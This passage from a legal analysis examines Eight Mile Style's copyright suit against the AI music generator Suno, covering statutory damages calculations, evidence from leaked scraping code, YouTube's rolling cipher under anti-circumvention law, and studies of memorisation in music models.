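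Eight Mile Style may own only part of some compositions. "Lose Yourself" has three writers, and "Stan" includes Dido's "Thank You". A co-owner can sue alone, but courts generally do not let it collect the other owners' share of actual damages. It is less clear how this limit applies to statutory damages, which do not have to match anyone's loss. Suno could argue that a publisher with half the rights in a song should receive at most half the award. If Eight Mile Style owned half of each of the 269 compositions and the court agreed, the maximum for infringement would be $20,175,000. Its actual shares have not been reported and probably vary from song to song.

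A label's claim over the recording of the same song should not reduce the publisher's award. In the *MP3tunes* case, the Second Circuit allowed separate awards for a song's composition and its recording when different companies owned them. Suno could therefore owe one award to Eight Mile Style for the composition "Without Me" and another to the label for Eminem's recording of it.

### Counting circumventions and removals

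Section 504 limits statutory damages to one award per work. Section 1203 instead allows an award for each act of circumvention and each violation involving copyright management information. Eight Mile Style appears to have counted one of each per composition, but a court could count far more or far fewer violations.

If Suno's software had to defeat YouTube's protection every time it downloaded a file, each download could count as a separate act of circumvention. Suno may have downloaded several recordings of "Lose Yourself", such as the original, a live performance and a karaoke version. Three downloads for each of the 269 compositions would raise the maximum for circumvention from $672,500 to about $2 million. Suno could argue that it ran one automated collection process, which defeated the protection once. If a court agreed, the maximum would be $2,500 for the whole catalogue. The court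 would also have to exclude any song that Suno obtained only from sources without an access control.

Removing copyright management information raises the same problem. According to Music Business Worldwide, Round Hill's complaint alleges that Bright Data's browser left out the headers and footers of web pages, where copyright information usually appears. The browser may have removed information from thousands of pages. Eight Mile Style would want the court to award up to $25,000 for each page or file, while Suno would prefer to count the choice of browser as a single violation.

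Courts have been reluctant to multiply violations by the size of the audience. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), the news agency had allegedly distributed a photograph with altered copyright information to more than a thousand subscribers. A Pennsylvania judge counted this as one violation because the agency had acted once. By that reasoning, Eight Mile Style could not count a separate violation for every person who heard a Suno song without credits. The ruling helps Suno less if its software processed each song separately.

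### What a jury might award

Either side can have a jury decide the amount of statutory damages. The Supreme Court established this in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), a later stage of the *Krypton* case. The trial judge had awarded $20,000 for each of 440 infringements, or $8.8 million. Feltner, who owned the television stations, won the right to a jury, which awarded $72,000 for each, or $31.68 million. At $72,000 for each of the 269 compositions, Eight Mile Style would receive about $19.4 million.

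Juries can award very different damages for the same conduct. Record labels sued Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, for sharing 24 songs online, and the case went to three juries. The first two found that she had infringed willfully and awarded $9,250 and $80,000 per song, respectively. The third considered only damages and awarded $62,500 per song. In 2012 an appeals court restored the first award. For 269 works, the three amounts would come to about $2.5 million, $21.5 million and $16.8 million, respectively.

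Some plaintiffs receive the maximum. In 2013 a New York jury awarded the photographer Daniel Morel $150,000 for each of eight pictures of the Haiti earthquake that Agence France-Presse and Getty Images had used without permission. It also awarded him a smaller sum for his claim over copyright management information, so a plaintiff can recover on both kinds of claim in one case.

Jurors can consider the publisher's losses, Suno's gains and the amount needed to deter others. They might punish a company that knowingly built its business on unlicensed songs, but they might also hesitate to give one publisher $40 million for 269 songs when Suno used millions of recordings and faces similar suits from other owners. Feltner, Thomas-Rasset and Morel did not involve AI and differ too much from this case to support a prediction, but they show that even a willful infringer may owe far less than the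 maximum.

### The $109 million claim against Meta

Eight Mile Style used a more aggressive formula against Meta. WFTV reported that it asked for $150,000 for each of 243 songs on each of three platforms (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp). That comes to $109,350,000, or $450,000 per song.

Multiplying by platform is hard to reconcile with the rule of one award per work. Meta owns all three services, so infringing a song on each of them would mean one company infringed one work three times. The normal maximum would then be $150,000 per song, or $36.45 million for all 243.

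The publisher's best argument for the larger number relies on the exception for separate infringers. *Statutory Damages* explains that a copyright owner can recover more than one award for a work if different defendants infringed it and are not jointly liable. In *Krypton*, the Ninth Circuit allowed separate awards when different stations under Feltner's control broadcast the same episode. Eight Mile Style could compare Meta's platforms to those stations.

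The comparison is weak because the stations were separate companies, each with its own liability. Eight Mile Style sued only Meta, accusing it of storing the songs in its music libraries and distributing them to users, according to Complete Music Update's *Eminem publisher sues Meta in “another case of a trillion dollar company* (2025). Ninth Circuit decisions are also not binding in Michigan, where the Meta case is being heard. Bloomberg Law's *Eminem Publisher Advances Core Copyright Claims Against Meta* (2026) reported that a judge there let the direct infringement claims over the 243 songs proceed in June 2026, but letting a claim proceed does not mean the judge accepted the damages sought.

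The publisher appears to have followed the rule more closely in the Suno case by counting each composition once, which makes its demand easier to defend. If it had counted each composition separately for each of the three sources named in The Source (YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius), it would have asked for $121.05 million for infringement alone.

### The Anthropic book settlement

The best-known payment by an AI company to copyright owners is much lower per work than Eight Mile Style's reported demand. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. At that rate, Eight Mile Style would receive $807,000 for its 269 compositions, less than 2% of the $47.7 million it reportedly wants.

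A settlement doesn't reliably predict a verdict, because both sides accept a known sum to avoid the risk of a worse result. The authors suing Anthropic might have lost at trial or on appeal. Anthropic faced theoretical maximum damages of about $72 billion, and even $750 per book would have cost it around $360 million. With that many books, a modest payment per work still adds up to a large total. Suno's maximum exposure to Eight Mile Style is far smaller, and the publisher may demand more per song because its works are few and valuable. Suno might spend more than $807,000 defending the case through trial.

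The books in the settlement also differed from Eight Mile Style's songs in ways that affect the price. Anthropic settled after the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, and the settlement covered books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It included only books whose owners had met registration deadlines similar to those in section 412, which left out many of the downloaded works. The included books ranged from bestsellers to titles that sold very few copies, and the $3,000 is an average. That average would probably undervalue "Lose Yourself" and might overvalue a little-known album track.

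Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries, but it did not have to destroy its models, according to Music Business Worldwide. Round Hill wants a court to order Suno to surrender or destroy copies of Round Hill's works held in model weights, the numerical settings that a model acquires in training. Reports of Eight Mile Style's suit do not mention such a request. If a court ordered Suno to withdraw a model and train a replacement without the disputed songs, the cost could exceed any of the three totals reported in the press.

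## Evidence of how Suno obtained the songs

All the reported damages totals depend on Suno having copied all 269 compositions. Public evidence shows that Suno collected an enormous amount of music, much of it from YouTube. No public document lists the songs it collected, so Eight Mile Style will need Suno's records to prove that it copied each composition.

### The leaked source code

The Source's account of the allegations names YouTube Music, the French streaming service Deezer and the lyrics website Genius. *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, a July 2026 article in 404Media about source code a hacker took from Suno, names the same three platforms. Eight Mile Style probably drew on that leak. The AI-written analysis from Hetzscholdt lists "alleged leaked source code" among the evidence in the new complaints, but press coverage of the suit has not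 confirmed the connection.

The hacker got in by infecting a Suno employee with a self-spreading program that steals login details, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in one file give the size of nine datasets that Suno had built:

| Name in the code | Hours |
|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
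| youtube_music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 |
| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| free sound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |

Together they come to 381,813 hours, or more than 43 years. "Ytm" probably stands for YouTube Music, in which case about 70% of the material came from there. Another file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. If that count and the 113,879 hours describe the same material, the average clip lasted about three minutes and 24 seconds, the length of an ordinary song. This suggests that Suno took whole tracks rather than short excerpts.

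The Genius entry is odd because Genius is known for text and does not host songs, though Apple Music subscribers can play them through its pages. The dataset may consist of recordings that Suno had matched with lyrics from Genius, which would help a model learn how singers and rappers deliver words. At the same average length, 17,615 hours would be roughly 310,000 songs. Genius began as a site for explaining rap lyrics, so such a collection would probably include Eminem's early hits. The code also searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to isolate the vocals. Record companies have often released a cappella versions of rap singles for DJs, and these contain the full lyrics.

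404 Media could not tell from the files exactly how Suno took material from platforms other than YouTube. Suno could have obtained lyrics indirectly. In Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v. Suno Complaint* (2025), musicians suing Suno in Illinois allege that the company took lyrics from sources like Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that includes pages from Genius. If Suno got the words of "Stan" that way, it did not have to bypass any barrier on Genius's own site.

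Suno told 404 Media that it had discovered a "limited security incident" in November 2025 and that the hacker had mainly obtained "outdated source code that is no longer in use". It did not call the code a fake, and its statement makes the code's authenticity harder to contest later. The code's age is a poor answer to a claim about past copying, since retiring a program does not undo the copies it made. Eight Mile Style need not rely on the stolen files, because it can ask the court to make Suno produce the originals.

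The age of the code could also help Suno argue that some claims are too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue after a claim arises. Suno launched a test version in July 2023, according to the labels' *First Amended Complaint*, so it must have copied some music more than three years before Eight Mile Style sued. But in the Ninth Circuit, the period normally starts when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have. Eight Mile Style can reply that Suno kept its sources secret and did not tell even the labels about its YouTube downloads until May 2025.

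### What Suno has admitted

Suno's statements in other cases are better evidence than the leak because using them doesn't require authenticating a hacker's files. A plaintiff can generally use a company's statements in one lawsuit as evidence against it in another. In the labels' first suit, Suno stated that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open internet". It put the total at tens of millions of recordings.

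Suno gave more detail in May 2025, when it answered written questions from the labels. According to Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), Suno acknowledged downloading audio files from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. Saving a permanent copy of audio that a service offers only for streaming is called stream ripping. In the German case brought by the royalty society GEMA, nobody disputed that Suno had trained its model on the six songs at issue, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). CMS adds that Suno had ripped the songs from YouTube.

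The leaked datasets cover only part of what Suno has admitted. At the average length worked out above, 381,813 hours amounts to fewer than seven million songs, well short of "tens of millions". A song or a website could therefore be missing from the leaked files and still be in Suno's collection.

Suno told the court that it had gathered its data while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like", but Music Business Worldwide notes that two of the services in the leaked code, Deezer and the stock library Pond5, charge for access. This does not prove that Suno bypassed a paywall, because Deezer also offers free 30-second previews and Suno could have paid for accounts. The publisher would need to see the download program, or records of how it ran, to know which explanation is right.

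The code also indicates that Suno used Bright Data to collect songs from YouTube. Bright Data sells access to proxies, computers that relay a customer's requests so that they seem to come from many visitors. A company has little reason to pay for this unless it expects a website to block its requests. Suno's use of the service could therefore help the publisher show that Suno knew YouTube objected to mass downloading, although it would not show that Suno believed the downloading was illegal.

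### From bulk collection to 269 songs

Suno's admissions establish that it collected music in bulk, but not that the collection held all 269 compositions. The public evidence is much stronger for the hits than for the rest. Because Suno gathered nearly every decent music file on the open internet, it almost certainly gathered "Lose Yourself", which is online in official videos, live performances, covers and karaoke versions. But the large streaming services each carry more than 100 million tracks, so a collection of tens of millions omits many songs. It might not include an obscure early song by one of the Bass Brothers' lesser-known acts, if any are among the 269.

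The labels have shown that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must disclose relevant evidence, can close this gap. They used it to inspect Suno's training data and ran the files through Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by comparing their acoustic "fingerprints" with those of known recordings. In UMG Recordings' *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026), they say they found millions of their own recordings. The number of files Suno collected is blacked out in the public version.

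The labels chose 61,026 of the matches and asked Judge Saylor to add them to the 560 recordings already in their case. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that he refused because of the delay, not because he doubted the matches. The labels then filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, described in PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

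Universal owns Eminem's label, so the labels' search probably covered his records. Coverage of the two suits does not show whether any of his records are on the lists. Even if they are, Eight Mile Style probably cannot simply use the results, because courts usually forbid parties to share confidential discovery material with outsiders. The publisher would have to ask Suno for the same access or get the Massachusetts court's permission.

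Fingerprinting also identifies only a particular recording, so the publisher would still have to connect that recording to a composition it owns. It can miss covers and live versions, which sound different from the original even though the composition is the same. Text is easier to search. If Suno kept the lyrics it collected, an expert could search them for distinctive lines from each of the 269 songs and find copies even where no recording could be recognised.

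Proving that Suno trained a model on a particular file requires further evidence. According to the labels, Suno removes duplicates and low-quality files, converts the rest to standard formats and trains on only part of what it collected. The leaked code also includes a comment that "non-music will be filtered out". That filter might have removed some of the spoken skits on Eminem's albums but kept the songs. To trace one file through this process, the publisher would need the lists of files that Suno used for each version of its model, which are not public.

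Eight Mile Style can win on infringement without proving that Suno trained on the songs, if Suno has no valid defence for the download itself. The training records matter more to Suno's defence. Suno argues that it copied music to train a model, which would be harder to argue for a file it downloaded, kept and never used.

Another publisher, Reservoir, may get these records first. It sued Suno in the same court on 21 October 2026 over 1,050 compositions and has asked for an accounting of all Suno's training data and scraping, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). Reservoir makes the same three claims that Eight Mile Style reportedly makes.

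### How the rolling cipher works

The claim that Suno got past a technical lock depends mostly on YouTube, because that is the only platform for which the public record describes both a lock and the tools that Suno used. Each YouTube video has one web address for the page that a viewer sees and another for the file containing the sound and pictures. YouTube hides the file's address and scrambles it with a method called the rolling cipher, which changes from time to time.

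To play a video, YouTube's player has to find the file, so it presumably unscrambles the address first. It doesn't offer the viewer a permanent copy. Tools such as YT-DLP get a working address for the file and save it. Broadly, they do this by examining the player program that YouTube sends to every browser and following the same unscrambling steps. When YouTube changes the method, the volunteers who maintain the tools update them.

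### Access or copying

Like Udio, Suno argues that anyone can watch YouTube for free, so YouTube's cipher only prevents copying and the ban on circumvention does not apply. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reported that Suno accused the labels of conflating "accessing" a song with "copying" it. The labels answer that YouTube gives the public access to a player but not to the file behind it.

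Saylor let the labels make this claim on 18 August 2026. He took three principles from earlier cases. First, a lock can control access even if many people are allowed through it, as with encrypted DVDs that anyone can watch on a licensed player. Second, a lock does not control access if another way in is open. Saylor quoted a 2004 appeals court decision, *Lexmark v. Static Control*, which compared this to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. Third, a person who goes through the lock in the normal way has not circumvented it, even without permission. In one case a company had used somebody else's password to enter a website, and the court found no circumvention because the password had worked as intended.

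Saylor rejected Suno's argument that YouTube's protection is not an access control because anyone can view the videos for free. By that logic, he wrote, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if film studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. He also saw no sign of an unprotected route to the file, because on the labels' account the only authorised way to reach it is through YouTube's player.

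The last principle is more promising for Suno. If YT-DLP follows the same unscrambling steps as YouTube's own player, Suno can compare it to the borrowed password. The publisher would prefer to compare it to the software in *Disney v. VidAngel*, which decrypted DVDs outside a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that only authorised players had been given the keys. The DVD comparison seems closer, because YouTube supplies the unscrambling steps only for use in its player. But DVD makers gave their keys only to licensed manufacturers, whereas YouTube sends its player program to anyone who opens the page. Saylor left the point open, writing that the tools might use an issued key, bypass the cipher altogether or fall somewhere in between.

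Two days later, he applied the reasoning from the labels' case in *Justice v. Suno*, the independent artists' case, according to Loeb & Loeb. Because the same judge made both rulings, the second is not independent support for the first.

In both rulings, Saylor tested only what the plaintiffs had alleged. Suno had asked him to dismiss the claim in *Justice*, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. In the labels' case, he was deciding whether they could amend their complaint, but he used the same test. He did not hear experts explain the cipher or decide whose account of it was correct. But he rejected the idea that free viewing automatically defeats the claim, and that view of the law would still apply after the evidence comes in. A California judge may find it persuasive but does not have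 to follow it.

The Munich court went further and held that Suno had circumvented the rolling cipher, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The court made this finding after argument on both sides, rather than assuming it for the sake of a motion. Suno therefore lacked the "lawful access" it needed to rely on a European exception for data mining. The finding is of limited use in California because European law protects locks against copying as well as locks against access, so the distinction Suno relies on in America matters much less in Europe.

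### A publisher and a lock on a recording

Eight Mile Style also faces a difficulty that the labels do not, because it owns neither YouTube's cipher nor the recordings behind it. It will probably argue that the cipher also protects the composition in each file. The statute's wording supports this argument, since Section 1201 covers access to "a work protected under this title", which includes compositions as well as recordings.

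Suno could respond that even if a recording is available on YouTube only through the player, the composition's words are on open lyrics pages and its music may be available as sheet music. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit held that a computer game's protection system did not control access to code and artwork that a buyer could already reach on his own computer. But that buyer already had the material, whereas Suno would be relying on different copies elsewhere. If any unprotected copy were enough, DVD encryption would lose its legal protection as soon as a film was shown on television. Lyrics pages also omit the music, so they do not give access to the whole composition.

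The lock must also operate with the copyright owner's authority. Eight Mile Style could meet this requirement by showing that it licensed its songs to YouTube on terms that allowed streaming but not downloading. Its arrangements with YouTube have not been reported. If YouTube had no licence for some of the songs, Suno could argue that Eight Mile Style never authorised anyone to lock or unlock them.

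*Justice* does not answer these questions. The plaintiffs there hold rights in both songs and recordings, so Saylor had no reason to ask what a publisher could claim alone. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a closer parallel from outside music. In August 2026 a federal court let Reddit pursue circumvention claims over SearchGuard, a system Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results. Reddit does not run SearchGuard, just as Eight Mile Style does not run YouTube's cipher. The court also held that the AI company Perplexity could plausibly be a direct circumventor because it set the parameters and conducted the queries itself. That would help Eight Mile Style if Suno tried to blame Bright Data or the makers of YT-DLP. But Reddit, too, has only survived a motion to dismiss. Reservoir owns compositions and sued Suno two weeks before Eight Mile Style, so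 its case may produce the first ruling on a publisher's right to rely on the cipher.

### What happened to the credits

Much less evidence is public about the claim that Suno removed copyright management information. Press reports do not specify which data Eight Mile Style says is missing. The claim is probably similar to the one in Reservoir's complaint, which, like Round Hill's, alleges that Bright Data's tools dropped this information.

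The labels state that their official YouTube uploads normally name the record label and the copyright owner and carry the ℗ symbol, which marks a sound recording. Those details identify the recording's owner, but Eight Mile Style needs information about the composition, such as its title and its writers' names. Some YouTube descriptions list songwriters, and Genius pages often credit both writers and publishers. Eight Mile Style's best example may therefore be a lyrics page whose words Suno saved without the credits.

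Suno's public statements point in both directions. It told 404 Media that it had trained on music files "and related metadata", which suggests that it kept at least some of the accompanying information. One of the leaked datasets has "tagged" in its name, though nobody has explained what the tags were. But Suno also says that it does not use artist names as a category of training metadata. Eight Mile Style could treat this as an admission that Suno discarded names. Suno could answer that leaving a name out of the training process does not remove it from the original file, and that an artist's name is not necessarily the name of a songwriter or copyright owner. (For Eminem, of course, it often is.)

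Even with clear proof of removal, Eight Mile Style would still have to prove that Suno acted intentionally and knew infringement was likely to follow. Saving only the audio and ignoring the credits can have an ordinary technical explanation, since a model learns from audio. Suno has a more sympathetic explanation for leaving out artists' names, because a model trained without them should be less able to imitate a particular artist on request.

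The music publishers' lyrics case against Anthropic shows what better evidence of intent might look like. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) let that case, which included a removal claim, continue. The publishers alleged that Anthropic deliberately chose a tool for extracting text from web pages because the tool left out copyright notices. A deliberate choice between two tools is stronger evidence of a company's intent than missing credits in its files.

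Nothing comparable has emerged about Suno. The labels complain that it called its training data "confidential business information" when they first accused it. Eight Mile Style could cite this as evidence of concealment, but it shows only that Suno refused to describe its collection, not that it removed names from it. Instructions to the engineers who cleaned the data, or messages in which they discussed why they should remove the credits, would be stronger evidence.

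## What songs generated by Suno can prove

Eight Mile Style can look for its songs in Suno's outputs as well as in Suno's files. Its complaint reportedly includes a generated track that repeats the lyrics of "Lose Yourself" word for word, and its amended complaint reportedly adds 108 more examples. An output can help prove that Suno trained its model on a song, and it can also be an infringing copy itself. How much an output proves depends largely on what the user typed to get it.

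### The reported examples

The Source says a user's written prompt produced the "Lose Yourself" track. Zazoom also mentions the track, but neither outlet says what the prompt contained or whether the output used the original's music as well as its words. The Express Tribune describes the complaint's examples more loosely, as music that allegedly reproduces parts of Eminem's lyrics and his vocal style. Only the lyrics help the publisher's copyright claim, because its rights do not cover style or voice.

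The 108 additions are very probably songs that Suno generated using material from 26 of the publisher's works, as Zazoom reports, rather than tracks used for training, as Klein reports. The unchanged damages total supports Zazoom's account, and so does Klein's remark that the 108 titles are a response to Suno's public denials of infringement. Outputs that copy the publisher's songs would be new evidence for the original accusation, whereas a longer list of training material would only repeat it. "Track" can mean either a commercial record or a Suno output, which may explain the confusion. But both articles are brief and second-hand, and the amended complaint could still prove Zazoom wrong.

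If Zazoom is right, the publisher has an average of about four outputs for each of the 26 works. They may be spread much less evenly, with dozens of versions of one hit and a single example for most of the others.

Journalists haven't reported who made the outputs or whether the prompts included Eminem's lyrics. The publisher's lawyers or consultants probably made them, because other plaintiffs have made their own. In *Poseidon v Suno*, the plaintiff states that it tested Suno with prompts aimed at particular recordings it owned. Suno's users can also share their songs publicly, so some of the 108 could come from ordinary customers.

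If Eight Mile Style made the outputs itself, Suno could argue that the copyright owner had authorised the copies. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, rejected a similar argument in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994). An investigator for a portrait company had asked a shop to copy the company's photographs, and the court held that his request did not make the copying lawful. A California judge does not have to follow that decision, but its reasoning fits this case well. Outputs made by ordinary users would still be more useful to Eight Mile Style, because they would show what Suno's paying customers receive.

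### Proof of training and infringing copies

A plaintiff without direct evidence of copying can prove it by showing that the defendant had access to its work and produced something suspiciously similar. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), the Ninth Circuit explained that the similarities only have to be ones that independent creation would be unlikely to produce. They need not be extensive or involve parts of the work that copyright protects. A plaintiff who claims that an output is itself an infringing copy faces a harder test and must show that the output is substantially similar to the song's protected expression.

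Producer tags, the short spoken or sung signatures that producers put in their records, illustrate the difference. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno faces another allegation of ‘stream-ripping’ from YouTube* reports that the independent artists in *Justice v. Suno* allege that Suno's outputs reproduced the tags of CashMoneyAP, DJ Mustard and others. If the user didn't ask for the tag, it most likely appeared because the training data contained records with that tag. But copyright does not protect a name or a very short phrase, so the tag alone would be a poor basis for an infringement claim over the composition.

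The same complaint cites an output that allegedly opened with "when marimba rhythms", the first words of "Sway", which Michael Bublé has recorded. Three words are little basis for claiming that the output copies the song, but they are some evidence that Suno trained on it, because few lyricists would arrive at them independently. They would not be evidence of training if the user had typed them.

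If a user pastes a song's complete lyrics into Suno, the output could infringe the composition because it contains all the words, but it would not show that Suno had trained on the song.

Given what Suno has admitted about its bulk collection, Eight Mile Style hardly needs an output to show that the company had "Lose Yourself". Outputs would be more useful as proof that Suno trained on the publisher's obscure songs, but those are the songs a model is least likely to reproduce.

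### Supplied lyrics and melodies nobody supplied

If a user pastes the full lyrics of "Lose Yourself" into Suno and the resulting track repeats them, the match shows only that the system follows instructions. A session singer with a lyric sheet could do the same without having heard the record. But if the user asked only for a rap about a nervous performer with one chance to succeed, and the track contained Eminem's several hundred words in the right order, the match could not plausibly be a coincidence.

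Even that result would not show which part of the system produced the words. A song generator can use a separate language model to write lyrics when the user supplies none. That model may have learned the words from lyrics websites, and another company may have trained it. The output could still infringe, but it would not prove that Suno's own music model had trained on a recording of the song.

A melody is better evidence when the user supplied only words. Crowell & Moring's *Copyright laws nuances pose challenges to AI music suits* describes such an example from the major record labels' 2024 complaint against Suno. The labels entered the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" with a description of 1950s rock and roll, and the output closely matched the original's distinctive rhythm and melodic shape. The complaint printed transcriptions of the two side by side. The labels gave Suno no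 notes, and a composer could set those lyrics to countless tunes, so a close match suggests that the model had learned Berry's tune.

Suno replied to the labels that they do not claim its outputs infringe their recordings. That reply would not work against Eight Mile Style, which does allege that Suno's outputs infringe.

Some of the similarity in "Johnny B. Goode" can be explained without copying. The syllables and stresses in a line suggest a rhythm. The labels' description also mentioned a 12-bar blues, which follows a standard sequence of chords. A musicologist would have to set aside these similarities before judging how much similarity in the melody remained.

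Rap makes this kind of evidence harder to find. Eminem delivers most of "Lose Yourself" without a sung melody, so an expert has fewer notes to compare. The guitar figure under the verses would be more useful, if it is part of the composition Eight Mile Style owns. If Suno received only the lyrics and returned that figure, Eight Mile Style would have strong evidence that the model had trained on the song. A similar pattern of syllables would be much weaker evidence, because the words partly determine it.

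The publisher could strengthen its examples with a controlled test. It could generate many songs with Eminem's lyrics and many with unrelated lyrics, using the same style description for all of them. If the guitar figure appeared repeatedly with his lyrics and never with the others, the style description could not explain it.

### From 26 works to 269

In the amended complaint, Eight Mile Style reportedly connects 26 of its 269 listed compositions, just under 10%, to Suno outputs. Each infringing output copies only the song it resembles, so an output that copies "Stan" cannot establish that any output infringed one of the other 243 compositions.

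The 26 works could be stronger evidence that Suno trained on the rest of the catalogue only if the publisher had chosen them fairly. Suppose it had picked 26 songs at random, tested each one, and found convincing proof of training every time. We could then be 95% confident that Suno had trained on at least 242 of the 269 songs. If 28 or more had been missing from the training data, a random selection of 26 would have avoided all of them less than 5% of the time.

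That calculation cannot be applied to the real examples, because the publisher had every reason to start with its hits and nobody has reported how many songs it tried. Matches for 26 songs would be impressive if it tested only those 26, but if it tested all 269, they would suggest that Suno does not readily reproduce most of the catalogue. The number of attempts per song matters too, since 108 matching outputs from 200 prompts would be very different from 108 out of 100,000.

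Failed attempts to reproduce a song would not clear Suno, though, because a model can train on a song and still be unable to reproduce it. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models are more likely to repeat training data that contains duplicates. In criticising the *Justice* ruling, McBrearty pointed out that the internet has far more copies of a hit than of an album track.

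Suno's records could provide a better sample. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A similar order against Suno would let Eight Mile Style search real users' songs for lyrics from all 269 compositions. The records would also show how often users received those lyrics and whether they had typed the words themselves.

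### GEMA v. Suno

A Munich court has already ruled on outputs made from supplied lyrics, in a suit that GEMA, the German royalty society, brought against Suno over six songs. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* lists the songs as "Forever Young", "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Daddy Cool".

GEMA made the outputs itself. According to CMS, it entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA argued that the outputs largely matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm. The matching lyrics proved little because GEMA had supplied them, so its argument depended on the music.

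Suno replied that copyright did not protect the works at issue and that, in any case, listeners could not recognise them in the outputs. It argued that its model contained mathematical patterns derived from the training data rather than copies of songs. It also denied responsibility for the outputs, which it blamed on GEMA's prompts.

On 31 July 2026 the court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that Suno infringed the songwriters' reproduction right by storing the songs in its model, and their right to make works available to the public by giving users the songs in outputs. It ordered Suno to stop using the six works without consent, provide information and pay damages. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Suno's argument that whoever writes the prompt is responsible for the output.

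GEMA describes the outputs as indistinguishable from the originals, while the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review quotes GEMA's milder phrase, "misleadingly similar". GEMA won the case and has an interest in the stronger description, but it has published examples that people can compare with the originals.

Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six songs in GEMA's case, so the court did not have to decide whether outputs can prove training. GEMA used the outputs to argue that the songs remained in the model after training. The ruling is therefore more useful to Eight Mile Style as a finding that Suno's model can retain famous songs than as a way to identify which songs Suno copied.

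The judgment is not final. Neither CMS nor GEMA mentions an appeal by Suno. OpenAI has appealed an earlier Munich ruling, from November 2025, in a case over song lyrics that GEMA won.

### What the German ruling leaves open

According to GEMA, the court also found that Suno's training in the United States violated US copyright law. An American judge can consider that reasoning but does not have to accept a foreign court's interpretation of US law, particularly on fair use.

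The ruling also does not settle whether a trained model is a copy under US law. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Eight Mile Style could argue that a model fits this definition if it can reproduce most of a song. Suno could answer that the model holds only numerical settings and needs the right prompt to produce anything. Courts outside the United States have disagreed on a similar question. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English judge held in November 2025 that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images used to train it.

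A court in California would also compare the songs differently. The Ninth Circuit first asks experts to compare the specific musical and lyrical elements of two works, leaving out the parts copyright does not protect. If the plaintiff gets past that stage, jurors decide whether an ordinary listener would find the works substantially similar. An output that persuaded the Munich judges might not persuade a jury, especially if the similarity lay in a rap's rhythm rather than a well-known tune.

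### Studies of memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" for a model's ability to reproduce particular training material, as opposed to general patterns. In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) studied Suno and YuE, a music generator that anyone can download, using English and Korean songs. Their tests of Suno included "Lose Yourself". They supplied text but no melody, and compared the results with the originals using automatic scoring tools and human listeners.

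The researchers illustrate their findings with "Lose Yourself" and describe Suno's version as "strongly aligned" with the original. They also report near-perfect similarity for "Gentleman" by the Korean singer Psy, with scores of 0.93 for melody and 0.97 for rhythm.

Across all the songs, prompts designed to trigger memorised music produced an average similarity of 91%. The average was 42.2% with paraphrased lyrics and 13.7% with random lyrics. These comparisons are the strongest part of the study for a plaintiff. If the outputs had matched the originals merely because they shared a genre, changing the words should not have made such a difference.

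However, the 91% average does not show how often Suno would reproduce the music of any one song, and automatic melody scores are an awkward measure for "Lose Yourself", which is mostly rapped. The publisher needs only one sufficiently close output to claim an infringing copy, but it would have to show the court that output rather than an average. The team also chose famous songs, so its results are weak evidence about the catalogue's obscure songs.

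*YuE* (2025), a paper by the developers of the YuE model, concluded more reassuringly that the model mostly recombined musical patterns instead of repeating whole songs. It compared 1,200 pieces of training music with 1,200 outputs, each generated from a 30-second audio clip and the original lyrics, which should have made copying more likely. It measured similarity with ByteCover2, a program that recognises different versions of a song from their melodies. The highest 1% of scores were significantly lower than those for known cover versions.

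Both studies can be right. *Bob's Confetti* focused on songs that millions of people know, while the YuE developers drew a much larger sample from their training data. Comparing entire songs can also miss a copied chorus if the rest is new. A generator could therefore produce original music most of the time and still reproduce parts of a few very famous songs, including some of Eight Mile Style's.

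Copying was also rare in an October 2026 audit of a system that generates stems, the separate instrumental or vocal parts of a track. For *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), researchers gave the system the exact inputs it had received in training, which are the most likely to bring out memorised music. They found one case of copying that the system's own record of its sources had missed, and none when they used inputs from outside the training set. They caution that a result of "none" is only as reliable as the detection method.

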